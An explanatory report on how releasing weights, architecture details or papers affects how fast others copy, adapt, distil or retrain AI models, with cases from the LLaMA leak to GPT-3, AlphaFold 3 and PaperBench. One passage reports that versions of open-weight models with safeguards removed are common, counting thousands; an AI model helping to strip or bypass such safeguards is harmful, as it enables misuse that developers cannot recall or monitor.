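# How releasing model weights or architecture details affects the speed of replication

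## What can be released, and what counts as replicating a model?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text, code or actions in response to what a user types. Its core is a neural network, a very large calculation whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. A developer sets the weights by training the network on huge amounts of text. Training is the expensive part, and once it is over, anyone with the weights and the code to run them can use the model on their own hardware without the developer's help.

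A closed model stays on the developer's servers, and customers use it through an app or an API, which lets their own software send requests to the model. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download. In one week of October 2026, Meta announced two closed models, Wonder and Wonder Full, on Monday and released the open-weight Muse Spark Open on Thursday, according to Anews' *Meta unveils new open AI model to rival Chinese competition* (2026). Partial disclosures are also common, such as a technical paper that describes the network's design but doesn't include the weights.

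Any of these can help other people get an equivalent system sooner than they would have on their own. The gap between open and closed models is already small by some measures. *Open-weight models*, an overview from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average in early 2026. How much a disclosure speeds up replication depends on what the developer releases and what the recipient wants to do with it.

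### What a developer can publish

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is a useful example because its developer published so much about it. The model has 671 billion weights. Its architecture is how many layers the network has, how large they are and how they connect. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives these settings in full. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so its network contains many sub-networks, and each token (a word or piece of a word) passes through only a few of them. Only 37 billion of the 671 billion weights are used for each token.

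Weights and architecture are useless without each other, and both need inference code, the program that feeds an input through the network and reads out the result. The Open Source Initiative, the organisation behind the standard definition of open-source software, counts all three as parts of an AI model. The need for matching code can cause delays. The Institute of Foundation Models (IFM), a laboratory at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, published one of its K2 Horizon models in a format for llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on ordinary computers. The main version of llama.cpp did not yet support the new architecture, so IFM's model card, *K2 Horizon 7B GGUF*, directed users to the laboratory's modified copy. A competent programmer who has the architecture can add the missing support, so the problem is only a nuisance.

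Making a model takes much more than running one. Training code is the software that adjusts the weights. Training data is the text, images or audio that the network learns from. The training recipe is the know-how for using the code and data, which covers the data mixture, the stages of training, the settings and the methods. Even detailed publications often leave out the data and recipe. DeepSeek's report covers the network thoroughly but barely describes where the 14.8 trillion tokens of training text came from.

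Developers also publish evaluation reports, which give scores on standard tests and often the results of safety testing. Scores aren't enough to build a model from, but they do show competitors that something is possible. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) lists that knowledge among the things that let a lagging company skip expensive experiments.

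### Open weights and open source

People often call any downloadable model "open source", but Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) prefer "open-weight" for most of them because the releases leave out the datasets and the training pipeline. Their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, acknowledges that outsiders cannot reproduce the training from end to end with the weights alone.

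The Open Source Initiative sets a much higher standard, part of which it frames as a test of replication. A developer must release the parameters (here, the weights), the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the data that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system". Some training data is private or under copyright, so the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, a companion explanation, asks only for the data that a developer can legally share. The developer must describe the rest, including how it obtained, selected and filtered the data.

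Prominent models are rarely released that fully. Mozilla examined 16 notable releases and found that none came with the complete data recipe, according to Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026). Public institutions have come closer. A Swiss consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, the data and the training code. IFM calls a model "360-open" when it also releases the model's training history and the composition of its data, as it did with the K2 Team's *K2-V2* (2025).

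Such labels are worth checking against the files. In MBZUAI's announcement of IFM's K2 Horizon models, an IFM director said that every model in the family came with its weights, code, training data and methodology. But the model card for one of them, *K2-Horizon-MoVA-36B-A4B*, listed only the final weights as released, with the data and training code to follow. The weights are enough to run the model, but anyone who wants to retrain it has to wait for the data and code.

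EU law has its own criteria for open-source models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain which models qualify for the open-source exemptions in the EU's AI Act. The developer has to publish the weights, information on the architecture and information on how to use the model, and must not charge for access. These criteria don't require publishing the training data, so a model can count as open source under EU law without meeting the Open Source Initiative's definition. Licences can add further conditions, such as the special terms tied to revenue for Mistral Medium 3.5, from the French developer Mistral. These conditions govern what people may lawfully do with the files but don't slow the download.

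A developer can open a closed model at any time, as Tse and colleagues point out, but cannot close it again, whatever the release is called.

### Five kinds of replication

"Replicating" a model can refer to several different tasks, so a claim about speed means little unless it is clear which task the claim is about.

Copying a model means downloading its weights and running them, which produces the same model. At one byte per weight, DeepSeek-V3 is about 671 gigabytes, which takes an hour and a half to download over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Running a model of that class takes powerful hardware, but desktop computers may be enough. Meta says that two Mac Studios with Apple's M5 Ultra chips can run Muse Spark Open.

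Adapting a model means starting from someone else's weights and changing what the model does. The usual method is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of data. As in the original training, the software measures the error in the network's predictions and adjusts the weights to reduce it. Because the network already handles language, code and many facts, a modest number of examples can be enough to teach it a new task or a new way of answering.

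Matching behaviour means getting a different model to act like the original, usually by distillation, in which a developer trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that distillation originally meant training a smaller student on the teacher's full probability distribution, meaning the probability the teacher assigned to every possible output. Most people now also use the word for training on the text the teacher produced. Training on text requires only the teacher's answers, so it can work on a closed model.

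Reimplementing means writing new code that does what the original code does. In a clean-room reimplementation, the programmers work from a functional description and have never seen the original code. Reimplementing a neural network produces software that implements the architecture but contains no trained weights.

Retraining a model from scratch means assembling data and running the whole training process. Even a faithful retraining will normally produce different weights from the original, so the sensible test of replication is whether the new model performs as well.

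| Kind of replication | What the replicator gets | Disclosure that helps most | What the replicator must still supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | The same model | Weights, with the architecture and inference code | Hardware to run it |
| Adapting | A changed version of the model | Weights; training code also helps | A small dataset, some computing time, skill in fine-tuning |
| Matching behaviour by distillation | Another model that acts much like it on chosen tasks | Access to outputs; weights also give the full probabilities | A student model, a good set of prompts, a training run |
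| Reimplementing code | New software of the same design, without learned numbers | Architecture or a functional description | Programmers and tests, then weights or a training run |
| Retraining from scratch | A new model of similar ability | Data, training recipe and training code; architecture helps | The full training compute, plus whatever data and know-how the developer withheld |

### What a training run costs

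The entry "full training compute" in the bottom row is where most of the difference lies, and a simple rule puts a number on it. Engineers count training in operations, meaning single additions or multiplications. When a token passes forward through the network, each weight takes part in roughly two of them, one multiplication and one addition. The software then works backwards through the network to find out how each weight contributed to the error, which costs about twice as much again. That makes six operations per weight per token, and so

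C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute, N the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. The rule comes from Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They left out the extra work of relating each token to the others in a long passage, which is small when the network is wide and the passages are short. Researchers still use it, with refinements: *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) keeps the two-to-one ratio of backward to forward cost but cautions that leaving out the weights that encode the vocabulary skews estimates for small models. The European Commission offers the rule to developers who must report their compute, and accepts estimates within 30 percent. One of its worked examples shows that small models are not always cheap. A model of 600 million weights, trained on 36 trillion tokens, took more compute than one of 3.8 billion weights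 trained on 3.3 trillion.

For DeepSeek-V3 the right N is the 37 billion weights active on each token:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Using all 671 billion weights would make the answer 18 times too high. The lower figure is also consistent with Epoch AI's estimate of 4 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek built on V3.

DeepSeek put the cost of this run at $5.576 million, based on about 2.8 million graphics processor (GPU) hours at an assumed rental price of $2 per hour. The sum excludes earlier research and trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data, as DeepSeek had said, but many people took it for the cost of developing the model. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* also corrects this misreading, and adds that only three to five other laboratories had done comparable engineering well.

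It is hard to know how much the omission matters for DeepSeek, but Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took 9.6 percent of spending on research and development compute at OpenAI, 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax, another Chinese developer. If DeepSeek's share fell in the same range, the total compute bill behind V3 would have been about $25 million to $58 million. This range is only illustrative, because the three shares have wide error bars and cover a year's models rather than a single model.

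### Why weights save so much more than a description

Suppose someone downloads DeepSeek-V3 and fine-tunes it on 10 million tokens, about the length of a hundred books. The same rule gives 2.2 × 10¹⁸ operations, about 1.5 million times less than the original training. DeepSeek needed 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, and at that rate the job takes 1.8 GPU-hours, or less than $4. The real cost would be higher, because a model with 671 billion weights has to be spread over many chips, small jobs use those chips less efficiently, somebody has to prepare the data, and some attempts fail. But even if all this raised the cost a thousandfold, it would still be under $4,000.

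Post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant, was also a small part of DeepSeek's reported costs, at about $10,000 of the $5.576 million. That share is probably low by current standards, because developers have since moved more of their effort into post-training. An adapter who starts from a raw model and wants to match the best current assistants should expect to pay much more.

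Distillation falls in between. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens of examples to pass R1's abilities to smaller models. Training a student with 32 billion weights on that text once takes around 8 × 10²⁰ operations, some 4,000 times less than training V3. The student scored 72.6 percent on AIME, a mathematics competition, and 62.1 percent on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, compared with R1's 79.8 and 71.5. A student with 1.5 billion weights scored only 28.9 and 33.8. Distillation took so little compute partly because the students were Qwen2.5 models, which the Chinese company Alibaba had already trained and released as open weights. Without such a model, a replicator would have to train a base model first.

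An architecture description reduces the cost of replication much less than released weights do. The replicator still has to find trillions of tokens and pay for roughly 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Epoch AI remarks that even a company that understood a rival's methods on the day of release would still need a new training run of perhaps three months. The description can reduce the need for experiments, which take up much of the budget, and this helps to explain why other developers reuse DeepSeek's published designs. Denain and Wu argue that a competitor who learns what works could in principle get the same results for a fraction of the original cost, but their evidence is mixed. MiniMax put a larger share of its spending into final runs than OpenAI did, as one would expect of a company that was learning from others, while Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's. Developers also need experiments to choose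 the data mixture and training settings, and a paper on the network's design may reveal little about either.

Someone who receives a model's weights can use the model without repeating the experiments or the training run that produced it. The weights are less helpful for training the next model from scratch, because the recipient can't easily infer the training recipe from them. A company that wants to train its own successor to DeepSeek-V3 may learn more from the technical report than from the 671 gigabytes of weights, if it can pay for the training run.

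## How quickly are published weights copied and adapted?

### The LLaMA leak of 2023

Meta's LLaMA was a family of language models with 7 billion to 65 billion weights. In February 2023 Meta began giving the weights to approved researchers, case by case, under a licence that ruled out commercial use. A week later someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and it spread quickly online, according to the security news site CyberScoop. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* said this was the first time a major technology firm's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public. People shared the weights by torrent, a system in which users download pieces of a file from one another, so Meta had no single server to shut down.

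| Date in 2023 | Days since research release | Days since leak | Event | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February | 0 | – | Meta offers LLaMA to approved researchers | – |
| 3 March | 7 | 0 | Download link appears on 4chan | – |
| 4 March | 8 | 1 | A user reports running the 7-billion-weight version at home | – |
| 10 March | 14 | 7 | The program llama.cpp runs LLaMA on a MacBook | – |
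| 13 March | 17 | 10 | Stanford researchers announce Alpaca | Under $600 |
| 30 March | 34 | 27 | A group led from Berkeley announces Vicuna | About $300 |

The user on 4 March needed about 22 gigabytes of graphics memory, according to gHacks' *Brace for impact*, which meant an expensive graphics card. Georgi Gerganov's laptop version needed far less because he used quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. Storing 7 billion weights takes 14 gigabytes at 16 bits each but only 3.5 gigabytes at four bits, and the model loses only a little accuracy.

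Alpaca and Vicuna were versions of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions and hold a conversation, which the original model did poorly. The Stanford team spent less than $500 generating 52,000 examples with an OpenAI model and less than $100 on three hours of training. Vicuna's $300 cost covers only training, which used about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. None of these figures includes salaries. Both projects combined adaptation with distillation, since the examples came from OpenAI's models.

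The leak explains only part of this speed. A university group could get the weights directly from Meta, so Alpaca is better evidence of how fast people adapt weights they already have than of how much time the leak saved. The leak mattered more to people whom Meta would never have approved, because it gave them the same files a week after the researchers got them.

### How many adapted versions exist now

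Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, tracks derivatives, which are models built from another model on the site. In August 2026 it counted 151,448 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models and 82,506 of Google's, according to figures quoted by the analyst firm Constellation Research. Developers added 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day during the first seven months of 2026.

Alibaba's own figure is more than 300,000 (Rai, 2026, *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*). That is about twice Hugging Face's count, according to TNW's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model*. Some of the gap may come from models that people share elsewhere, since Alibaba runs its own distribution site. Hugging Face's count is safer to use because Hugging Face is independent of Alibaba.

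DeepSeek's models have been adapted far less often. An earlier Hugging Face article, *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem*, counted 6,000 derivatives for DeepSeek, compared with 113,000 for Qwen and 27,000 for Meta's Llama. Size probably explains much of the gap. DeepSeek's best-known models have hundreds of billions of weights, while Alibaba has released more than 460 Qwen models, many of them small. The Qwen model with the most derivatives has only half a billion weights, according to Hugging Face's *Architectural Choices in China's Open-Source AI Ecosystem*. Derivative counts therefore reflect how easy a model is to adapt more than how capable it is.

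The counts also overstate how productive adaptation is. Many derivatives are just compressed or repackaged copies. Unsloth, an account that specialises in these, is the third-largest source of derivatives on the site. Hugging Face (2026) found that about half of all the models it hosted had fewer than 200 downloads.

Some derivatives are versions with the safeguards removed. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) reports hundreds of them for gpt-oss, the pair of open-weight models that OpenAI released in August 2025 after testing them for misuse. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* found more than 8,000 models, from all developers, under a common label for such versions. Peter Garraghan, founder of the AI security company Mindgard, says in the same article that every open-weight model has a version like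 this. These counts show that removal is routine, but not how soon after release the first altered version of gpt-oss appeared.

### Why a developer cannot take a release back

After the LLaMA leak, Meta sent takedown requests to a site that hosted copies. A takedown can remove a link but not the copies people have already downloaded. The developer also can't see how people use a downloaded model or switch it off. Anthropic recently banned accounts for misusing its Claude models, as CBS News notes, and it could do so partly because Claude runs on systems that Anthropic oversees.

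If the developer of a closed model finds a flaw, it can replace the model on its servers, and every customer gets the new version. The developer of an open-weight model can only publish a corrected version and hope that people install it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) describes this as shifting maintenance to the adopter. A careful company may update within days, but someone who likes the flaw because it makes the model easier to misuse has no reason to update.

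Derivatives make flaws in released weights harder to fix. A model fine-tuned from flawed weights usually inherits the flaw, and correcting the original doesn't fix the derivative. The person who made the derivative has to repeat the fine-tuning on the corrected weights, and then its users have to download the result. There are 151,448 Qwen derivatives, many of them barely used, so a lot of this work will never happen.

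Permanence also has advantages. A hospital that has tested one version of an open-weight model can keep running that version, whereas the provider of a closed model may change or retire it. Commey lists control over version changes among the reasons businesses choose open weights.

### The hardware that a very large model needs

Getting the weights is now much easier than running them, at least for the biggest models. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights, 400 times as many as the smallest LLaMA. Moonshot opened hosted access on 16 July 2026 and released the weights on 27 July, the deadline it had set in its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026).

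At four bits each, 2.8 trillion weights take up 1.4 terabytes. Willison (2026) reports in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that the actual download is 1.56 terabytes. It is larger because the files also hold scaling factors and keep some parts of the network at higher precision. Downloading them takes about three and a half hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection.

K3, like DeepSeek-V3, is a mixture-of-experts model, and it uses 104 billion of its weights on each token, according to its model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. Using only some of the weights reduces computation but hardly reduces the memory needed. The network picks different experts for each token, so all of them have to be ready in fast memory, along with working space for the conversation. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the developers of a popular program for serving models, says that K3 "can barely fit" on a machine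 with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, which have about 2.3 terabytes of memory in total. The previous chip, the B200, has less memory, so K3 needs at least 16 of them. It needs 32 of the older H100s, according to the hardware list in SGLang's *Kimi K3*, the documentation for a rival program.

| Model | Number of weights | A setup that can run it |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 21 billion | A computer with 16 GB of suitable memory |
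| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | One 80 GB data-centre chip |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, compressed | 125 billion | A DGX Spark, Nvidia's desktop AI computer |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 8 B300, 16 B200 or 32 H100 chips |

Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips for K3, and Commey uses that figure to argue that being able to download the model is far from being able to use it. There is a gap, but the recommendation is for serving K3 efficiently, and the model can run on many fewer chips. Hyperstack, a company that rents out chips, had K3 answering questions on 32 H100s the day after the weights came out, at a rental price of $64 an hour. At that rate, an afternoon costs a few hundred dollars and a month of continuous use costs about $46,000, which most individuals can't afford but many companies and well-funded criminal groups can.

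Ordinary fine-tuning of K3 takes much more hardware than running it, because the computer has to store each weight, the latest correction to it and a running record of past corrections. A common rule of thumb is 16 bytes per weight for all of this, which for K3 makes about 45 terabytes, or the memory of some 560 H100s. Other methods freeze the original weights and train a small number of extra ones, so they need little more memory than running the model does, but they still take skill. *When Models Meet Users* (2026), a study of discussions on Hugging Face, found that about a fifth of the threads on fine-tuning were requests for help with the process. The discussions centred on smaller models, and even there the methods that train only extra weights caused compatibility and performance problems. People can fine-tune the smaller gpt-oss model on consumer hardware, according to its model card,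 OpenAI's *gpt-oss-20b*, which also lists 7.4 million downloads in a single month.

### Ways around the hardware problem

The quickest way to use a very large open model is to pay someone else to run it. On the day Moonshot published K3's weights, Willison found seven companies already selling access through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Most charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Their customers need no special hardware, but the host can see and refuse their requests. People who want privacy or want to avoid monitoring still have to get the chips to run the model themselves.

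The eleven-day wait helps explain how the hosts managed this. Moonshot spent part of it working with hosting companies and open-source maintainers, and vLLM previewed its support for K3 a week before the weights came out. Inferact, a vLLM partner, had also trained a small helper model that drafts several tokens at a time for K3 to check. The helper roughly tripled the speed for a single user on 16 Nvidia GB300 chips, from 118 to 370 tokens a second. Without this preparation, hosts would have had to write support for an unfamiliar architecture after the release, so the wait delayed downloads more than it delayed use.

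Developers vary widely in how long they wait to publish a model's weights. RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models* reports that Chinese developers typically publish them 10 to 14 days after a model first appears, while American developers often take a hundred days or more. Commey's examples include a wait of 264 days for the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 and no wait for DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss.

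Compression helps people who want to run a model themselves. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next would take 250 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, but Unsloth offers a 72.5-gigabyte version, which Willison ran on a desktop machine (Willison, 2026, *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*). Heavier compression usually reduces accuracy. It also shrinks K3 less, because Moonshot trained that model to work at four bits per weight. At two bits, K3 would still take 700 gigabytes.

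Distilled versions let people without a server run a smaller model. DeepSeek published six of them alongside R1, so these users could start on the day of its release. The smaller models were weaker than R1, to a degree that depended on their size. The 32-billion-weight version stayed close to R1 in mathematics, while the smallest fell far behind on competition problems. Ordinary users usually can't run the strongest open models on their own machines, but they can use the full model through a host or run a reduced version at home.

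### What licences restrain

K3's licence requires any company that sells access to models and has revenue above $20 million over any 12 months, counting its affiliates, to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Almost every cloud platform that resells models is above that threshold, according to the newsletter Interconnected. Companies and researchers can still run K3 internally for free, so the licence mainly affects hosts and the people who rely on them because they lack the hardware to run K3 themselves. It did not stop seven hosts from offering K3 on the first day. It may matter more if the US government decides to restrict Chinese models, since officials could, Interconnected argues, block a contract with Moonshot more easily than a free download.

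Other licences are less restrictive. OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that allows commercial use and modification. According to RedMonk, Alibaba used the same licence for the 27-billion-weight version of Qwen3.8-Max but put commercial restrictions on the 2.4-trillion-weight version. RedMonk also points out that it is legally unsettled whether copyright covers weights. If it doesn't, licences that rely on copyright may be hard to enforce.

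Even an enforceable licence mainly restrains people who intend to obey it. Meta's terms for LLaMA did not stop people from sharing the weights by torrent, but the Stanford team held back Alpaca's weights while it discussed their release with Meta. *Runaway LLaMA*, a commentary published soon after the leak, observed that bad actors would use the leaked model while conscientious researchers respected Meta's copyright.

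## How quickly can a system be rebuilt from its published description alone?

Copying published weights takes hours, but outsiders who have only a paper must build and train the model themselves. Three cases show how long this has taken: OpenAI's language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, and AlphaFold 3, a system that predicts the shapes of biological molecules. Each time, the developer published a paper but withheld the best trained model, at least at first, and outsiders built their own.

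### GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. It had trained four sizes, from 124 million to about 1.5 billion weights, but at first released only the smallest because it worried that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abusive posts. The other three sizes followed in May, August and November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) calls this a staged release and says it gave OpenAI time to study the risks of each size before publishing the next.

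In August 2019, about six months after OpenAI announced GPT-2 and before it released the largest version, two master's students at Brown University published their own 1.5-billion-weight model. They had no previous experience with language models, according to *OpenGPT-2* by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues. Training would have cost about $50,000 at cloud prices, but Google provided the computing time.

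OpenAI knew of at least five replications of GPT-2 by then, according to IFLScience's *The creators of this fake news generator once said it was too dangerous to release*. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, also replicated the model and planned to publish it, but decided not to after talking to researchers. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that secrecy was no longer an option. OpenAI had already described the model and released a small version, so motivated people could rebuild the large one whatever OpenAI did.

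But the Brown students had more than OpenAI's paper to work from. They modified the code of Grover, a similar model from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, and kept most of its training settings. They started their data collection from someone else's web-scraping program. To split text into tokens, they used the encoder that OpenAI had released with its small models. They took six months with the help of this public code, and a team working from the paper alone would probably have needed longer.

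The paper was vaguest about data. OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on web pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted, but it gave few details of how it cleaned them. The students had to invent their own filters, and emailing OpenAI's researchers didn't get them the details they wanted. They saw samples of the original data only afterwards, and these included shorter documents than their filters had allowed and no very long ones. Even so, their model predicted text about as well as the original on most test datasets, as measured by perplexity, so by that measure the missing details did little harm.

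The students spent $50,000, more than the roughly $43,000 that OpenAI's own training run cost. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026), gives the OpenAI figure, which covers the use of 32 of Google's chips for a week. OpenAI's paper saved the students much of the design work, but they still had to pay for a full training run.

Training a model of this class has since become very cheap:

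| Date | Time on eight H100 chips | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 24 hours | $672 |
| January 2026 | 3.04 hours | $73 |
| March 2026 | 2.02 hours | Under $50 |

The first row comes from Tom's Hardware's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672*, and the last row assumes January's hourly price. Karpathy calculates that the cost has fallen by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2019. The 2026 models beat GPT-2 on CORE, which combines scores from 22 tests, so they match its general ability without being copies of it.

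Better chips explain part of the fall. Much of the rest comes from methods that people have shared since 2019, many of them through the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small GPT-2-style model as fast as possible. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI systems, sorted the contest's records by where the ideas came from. Contestants invented some, such as Muon, a method for updating the weights, and adapted others from published work or took them unchanged from a paper or software library. Switching to a dataset from Nvidia accounted for most of the improvement between January and March 2026, and the time fell from 2.76 hours to 2.02 with that switch. None of this required further disclosure about GPT-2, so an old description becomes easier to act on as public knowledge grows.

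### GPT-3

GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, was much harder to rebuild. OpenAI published details of its architecture, training process and settings in May 2020, but withheld the weights and later sold access through an API. Ben Cottier traced what happened next in *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a Rethink Priorities study of nine models that he researched mostly in 2022.

Meta published the first successful deliberate replication of GPT-3, OPT-175B, in May 2022, 23 months after GPT-3. Cottier counted a model as a replication if it had the same architecture and performed within 2 percent of the original on the same tests. OPT-175B barely qualified, since it was about 2 percent less accurate on average over 14 tests, and Cottier admits that the threshold is somewhat arbitrary. The only other explicit attempt he knew of, by the independent research collective EleutherAI,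 had not succeeded.

Companies that wanted a model like GPT-3, but not an exact copy, could move much faster. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, by December 2020, seven months after OpenAI's paper, though it didn't publish the result for another year. Cottier argues that DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and chips, but learned from GPT-3 how useful such a model would be and how predictably language models improve with size. He guesses that without OpenAI's papers on GPT-3 and on scaling, another developer would have needed about six months to make either discovery, with a 90 percent confidence interval of one to 18 months.

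Most other groups lacked the computing power to replicate GPT-3. Cottier was fairly confident that no university, very small company or independent group had publicly built a comparable model on its own within two years of GPT-3's release. He estimated that Meta spent about $6 million on compute for OPT-175B, including experiments and failed runs, with $1.7 million spent on the final run. For GPT-3, he estimated a total of $49 million, with $12 million spent on the final run. Newer hardware explains much of the saving, since Meta's chips could be up to six times as efficient as OpenAI's. Better public software and methods also made replication easier.

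The study also estimates what particular disclosures were worth, which few others have tried to do:

| Item | Developer affected | Best guess | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training settings, which OpenAI published | EleutherAI | 1 month saved | 0 to 3 months |
| Open-source training code, which was lacking | EleutherAI | 2 months lost | 1 to 6 months |
| Open-source training code, which was lacking | Meta | 2 weeks lost | 1 to 6 weeks |
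| Large datasets and the code to prepare them, which were lacking | EleutherAI | 4 weeks lost | 1 to 10 weeks |

The EleutherAI rows refer to GPT-NeoX-20B, the smaller model that the group did finish. Cottier also estimates that publishing all the training settings saves a replicator about 8 percent of the total compute bill, or roughly half a million dollars for a project the size of Meta's.

These effects are small compared with the 23-month wait for OPT-175B. Cottier estimates that the lack of code delayed Meta by two weeks, with six weeks at the top of his range. If that is right, fuller documentation would not have brought the model forward by much. Computing power and skilled people were the larger obstacles, and some of the 23 months may have passed before Meta decided to try. Cottier acknowledges that his estimates are rough. Many span a factor of ten, and some of his conclusions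 rest more on argument and intuition than on hard evidence.

### AlphaFold 3

Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs published AlphaFold 3 on 8 May 2024. The system predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, including DNA, RNA and potential drugs. The paper came without code. According to *Addendum* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024), a later note to the paper, researchers could use the system for free on a website, but only for non-commercial work.

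*Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* described the system very thoroughly, with pseudocode (an algorithm's steps written out, but not as a working program), network diagrams and tables of training settings. It set out three stages of training, which used progressively larger pieces of molecular structures. All the scientific data behind the training set were publicly available, chiefly from the Protein Data Bank, a worldwide archive of molecular structures. Rebuilders therefore knew where to get the data, whereas the students who rebuilt GPT-2 had to guess some of the sources.

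By September 2024, about four months after the AlphaFold 3 paper, the Chinese company Baidu had released a rebuild called HelixFold3, and the start-up Chai Discovery had released Chai-1. A team led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) released Boltz-1 in November. Other rebuilds include Protenix, from TikTok's owner ByteDance, and OpenFold3.

Wohlwend, Corso and colleagues (2025), in *Boltz-1 Democratizing Biomolecular Interaction Modeling*, report accuracy comparable to AlphaFold 3's. They released the weights, data and code for training and running the model under a licence that allows commercial use. DeepMind published code for running AlphaFold 3 in the same month Boltz-1 appeared, but under a licence that rules out commercial use, as Elofsson notes in *AlphaFold3 at CASP16*. A drug company that wanted to run such a system itself therefore still had a good reason to prefer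 a rebuild.

Later comparisons suggest that the match was close but incomplete. One of the hardest tasks is predicting how an antibody attaches to its target. AlphaFold 3 succeeded in 47.9 percent of cases in a test called FoldBench, well ahead of the other models, according to the review article *AI-driven drug reposition for pathogens*. *Analysing open-source protein folding models for nanobody binding prediction* describes Boltz-2, the 2025 successor to Boltz-1, as more accurate than the original but still slightly behind AlphaFold 3.

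Results on antibodies also depend on how much computing power the user applies. AlphaFold 3's predictions vary with the random starting point, and in the AlphaFold 3 paper, the best-ranked antibody predictions kept improving even at 1,000 starting points. A rebuild tested from only a few may look worse than it is, so a fair comparison has to use the same number of starting points for every model.

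The rebuilders have gone beyond the original in one respect, because *Boltz-2* also predicts binding affinity, or how tightly a small molecule attaches to a protein. Affinity helps chemists judge whether a drug is potent enough to work, so someone choosing between the two systems may care more about it than about a small difference in structural accuracy.

### What a description leaves out

The main obstacle to rebuilding GPT-2 was a lack of data, and for GPT-3 it was a lack of computing power. A third obstacle is a lack of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that skilled people have but haven't written down. This know-how includes knowing which approaches failed, since papers mostly report the ones that worked, and recognizing early that a training run is going wrong.

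A larger compute budget can partly make up for less expertise. Cottier estimated in 2022 that with a total compute budget of about $2 million, only the top three to seven AI laboratories had the people and hardware to replicate GPT-3. With about $10 million, four people would be enough if they had a combined two years' experience training models with at least a billion weights, because they could train less efficiently and survive more failed runs. The top laboratories' expertise and hardware were therefore worth around $8 million of compute to someone replicating GPT-3, though both budgets are very uncertain.

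Some of the trouble comes from other companies' tools rather than from the original developer. *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, a replicator's own account, complains at length about Google's confusing documentation and the poor error messages in its software, problems that a better paper from OpenAI would not have solved.

Papers also leave out details that their authors take for granted. OpenAI researchers built PaperBench to test whether AI agents can replicate machine-learning papers, and they added clarifications from the original authors to every paper. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) also reports that the original authors' code was often incomplete or contained bugs, so someone with both the paper and the code may still have gaps to fill.

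### Can AI agents do the rebuilding?

An AI agent is a model that can complete a task by taking a series of actions, such as writing and running programs. If agents can turn a paper into a working system, the shortage of skilled people becomes less of an obstacle. PaperBench tests this on 20 papers from a leading 2024 conference. The agent gets the paper and the clarifications, but must write all the code itself without looking at the authors' code. The testers then run its program on a fresh machine, and another AI model grades the result. The grading uses a total of 8,316 criteria, which the test's designers wrote with the papers' authors.

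The first scores, from early 2025, were low. The best agent in the main test, using Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 21.0 percent. OpenAI's o1 reached 24.4 percent with a different set-up that stopped it from finishing early. It scored 43.4 percent on a version of the test that only checks whether the code looks right, so writing plausible code was evidently easier than getting it to run and produce the published results.

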